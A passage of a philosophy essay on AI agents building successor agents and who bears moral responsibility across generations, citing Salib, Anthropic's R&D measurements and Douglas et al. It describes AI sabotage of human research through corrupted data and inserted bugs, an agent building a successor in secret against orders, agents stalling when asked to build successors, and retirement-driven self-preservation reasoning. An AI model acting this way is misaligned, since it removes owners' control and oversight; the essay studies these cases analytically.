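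However, people often choose to change in ways they can't predict, for example by going to university, because they trust their later judgement. An agent with that attitude would have less to fear from improving itself.

### Whether it would wait for a solution

The agent may be better than we are at alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its creator intends. Salib thinks this would matter only if it learned alignment early enough. Most people can understand why a powerful system with the wrong goals is dangerous, few can build better AI, and nobody has solved alignment. If machines acquire these abilities in the same order, they will understand the danger before they can improve themselves, and will wait until they solve alignment. He therefore predicts that progress would level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the machines could decide. If alignment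 turned out to be easier than improving AI, machines wouldn't need to wait, but humans would probably solve it soon as well.

Some improvements, such as running the same program on faster chips, hardly require alignment. Salib accepts that this would be relatively low-risk, though he thinks even extra speed might change the agent's priorities.

A more serious problem is that an agent needs only a good enough chance that its successor will share its goal, not a perfect solution. Suppose it expects to make 10 tonnes of paper clips by itself, 100 with a successor that shares its goal, and none if the successor's goal is different. The successor is worth building if the chance of a shared goal is above 10%, since 0.1 × 100 = 10. If its owners plan to retire it next month and it expects to make only one more tonne, a chance above 1% is enough. Salib mentions that people are likely to stop running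 obsolete systems, but he treats this as a reason for machines to obstruct human research. It could also lead a machine to risk building a successor of its own.

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about the dangers of superintelligence, disagrees with Salib. It argues that AI systems able to improve themselves probably will, though perhaps not in ways we would like. Which view is right may depend largely on how much the system already has to lose.

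### Whether others would push it

Competition could make agents build successors that none of them wants. Salib thinks machines might escape an arms race more easily than human developers, because they could show each other their code, identical copies could predict each other's choices, and there might be only a few of them at first. He also imagines machines corrupting researchers' data and adding bugs to their programs so that humans can't build anything stronger. Such sabotage might prevent one kind of displacement, but machines that secretly decide what their owners may build have already partly displaced them.

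Developers can apply a simpler kind of pressure by retraining a model that stalls when asked to help build the next one, or by giving the work to another model. The models that remain in use will then be those that help. An agent can build a successor without wanting one, just as a bookkeeper can train her replacement because her manager told her to.

### How much AI builds AI now

Most public evidence of AI building AI comes from what companies choose to release, as CSET's *When AI Builds AI* points out. On 17 September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a way to measure the share of the company's AI research that its model Claude carries out. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of that work in August, up from less than 1% in February, meaning it could do most of a task from a general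 instruction while a human supervised. Anthropic said Claude was not fully autonomous in any part it measured. These figures are self-reported, and Claude models did the rating, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains. On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI itself, while Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. On 10 November Anthropic declared that it had met its own threshold for AI doubling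 the pace of progress, but explained that this rested on what it expected from future models, as quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

None of this refutes Salib, who predicted a plateau only if AI systems could influence whether better ones were built. But it shows that people can use an AI to build a better one without first finding out whether it would choose to do so.

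### What a human answers for after one step

*Moral responsibility for computationally designed products* (Douglas, Howard and Lacey, 2021) examines a shorter chain, in which someone uses software to design a physical object. Engineers have designed spacecraft antennas with programs that imitate evolution. Such a program starts with random designs, scores them, keeps mostly the best, then mixes and alters those to make new ones. It repeats this until a design scores well enough or it reaches a set number of rounds. No human draws the antenna, and the result may surprise everyone, but people still choose the range of designs the program can search and the formula that scores them.

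Douglas and colleagues hold that the people and the software both cause the design, but the people are morally responsible for it. They reach this conclusion from three views. If software is an ordinary tool, responsibility stays with the people who make and use it. If machines should have built-in ethical limits, a design program's limits still come from its developers. If people and machines are responsible together, the people are still responsible.

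They then divide this responsibility between users and developers. A user who asks for a bracket that holds 50 kilos but needs one that holds 100 must answer for the result, while the developers must answer for software that simulates metal badly. Answering for something means explaining what happened, and users or developers deserve blame only if the explanation shows that they were careless. Even when nobody could have predicted a flaw in the software, the developers must fix it so that the same failure doesn't happen again.

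Douglas and colleagues conclude there is no responsibility gap. This seems right about the duties to explain and repair, but they also allow that some flaws may be nobody's fault, which is close to what Matthias meant by a gap.

If the estate owner asks her agent to design a second agent for repairs, she is in the user's position. Suppose she asks only for low costs, and the second agent stops mending the oldest cottages because they cost the most to mend. She asked for the wrong thing, much like the person who needed a stronger bracket, and she could easily have foreseen the problem.

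### What a human answers for after ten steps

Unlike a product such as a bracket, a successor may design its own successor. The owner's agent sets the goals and limits of the next agent, which sets those of the one after it. Douglas and colleagues' account connects a product to people through certain choices, and by the tenth generation machines have made nearly all of them. The owner chooses only to start the process and to let it continue.

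In 1859 Thomas Austin released about two dozen rabbits on his estate in Australia to hunt, and within decades rabbits were destroying crops and pasture across much of the country. He couldn't have known which fields their descendants would eat, but he would have known that they would breed. If we blame him, it should be for releasing animals he couldn't call back, rather than for any particular farmer's lost crop. We can likewise use tracing to blame the owner for starting a line of agents with no way to stop it, and for the kinds of harm she could have expected.

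Small risks add up over the generations, as they do over repeated releases of risky models. If each generation has an independent 95% chance of keeping the off switch intact, the switch has only about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations.

The number of generations matters less than how many have passed since a person last understood the agents well enough to stop them. If the owner tests every new agent and can refuse it, the tenth is almost as much her choice as the first. But such checks take time, and The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next, so that humans have time to study it. The wait would keep people responsible in a useful sense only if they studied the model, instead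 of approving it without examining it as the owner did.

Repairs also become harder with each generation. If a fault appears after one step, the owner can correct her instructions and try again, but after ten she first has to find out which generation introduced it. She should therefore keep a copy of every generation and a record of what its creator told it to do.

### Whether the agent in the middle can share the blame

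Something can cause harm without being a moral agent, as rabbits do, but only a moral agent can deserve blame. Salib's paper-clip system could refuse to build a successor without being a moral agent. It would be protecting its paper clips, so it would deserve no praise for refusing.

If none of the ten agents is a moral agent, any blame belongs to people, although they may not be to blame if they took every reasonable precaution. This differs from the problem of many hands, because adding machines to the chain doesn't add anyone who could be responsible.

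If the owner's first agent is a moral agent, it can be to blame for recklessly building the next one. Some philosophers, however, think an agent is excused if it was designed to act as it did. The owner's blame then depends on what she told the agent to do. If she ordered it to build a successor as fast as possible, both may be fully to blame, like an engineer who cuts corners and the manager who ordered it. If she forbade it to build one and it did so in secret, she may be blameless if she had good reason to trust it.

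If a machine isn't a moral agent, forbidding it to build a successor is more like installing a safeguard than giving an order. If the machine builds one anyway, we should ask how well the person who forbade it tested that safeguard.

Even well-founded trust weakens when each person chosen goes on to choose the next. A shopkeeper can reasonably let a manager she has known for years hire a cashier. She has much less reason for confidence if that cashier later hires the next manager, who hires another cashier, and so on until she has met no one who works in her shop.

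The agent in the middle may also have a complaint of its own. This requires it to be a moral patient, but not a moral agent. Suppose the owner orders her agent to build its replacement, then deletes the old agent. Its position is like that of the translators whose corrections trained the system that took their jobs, except that it couldn't resign, so she can hardly reply that it had a fair chance to avoid the loss. If it would have been content to go on keeping the accounts, she could have let it do so while the new agent ran the estate.
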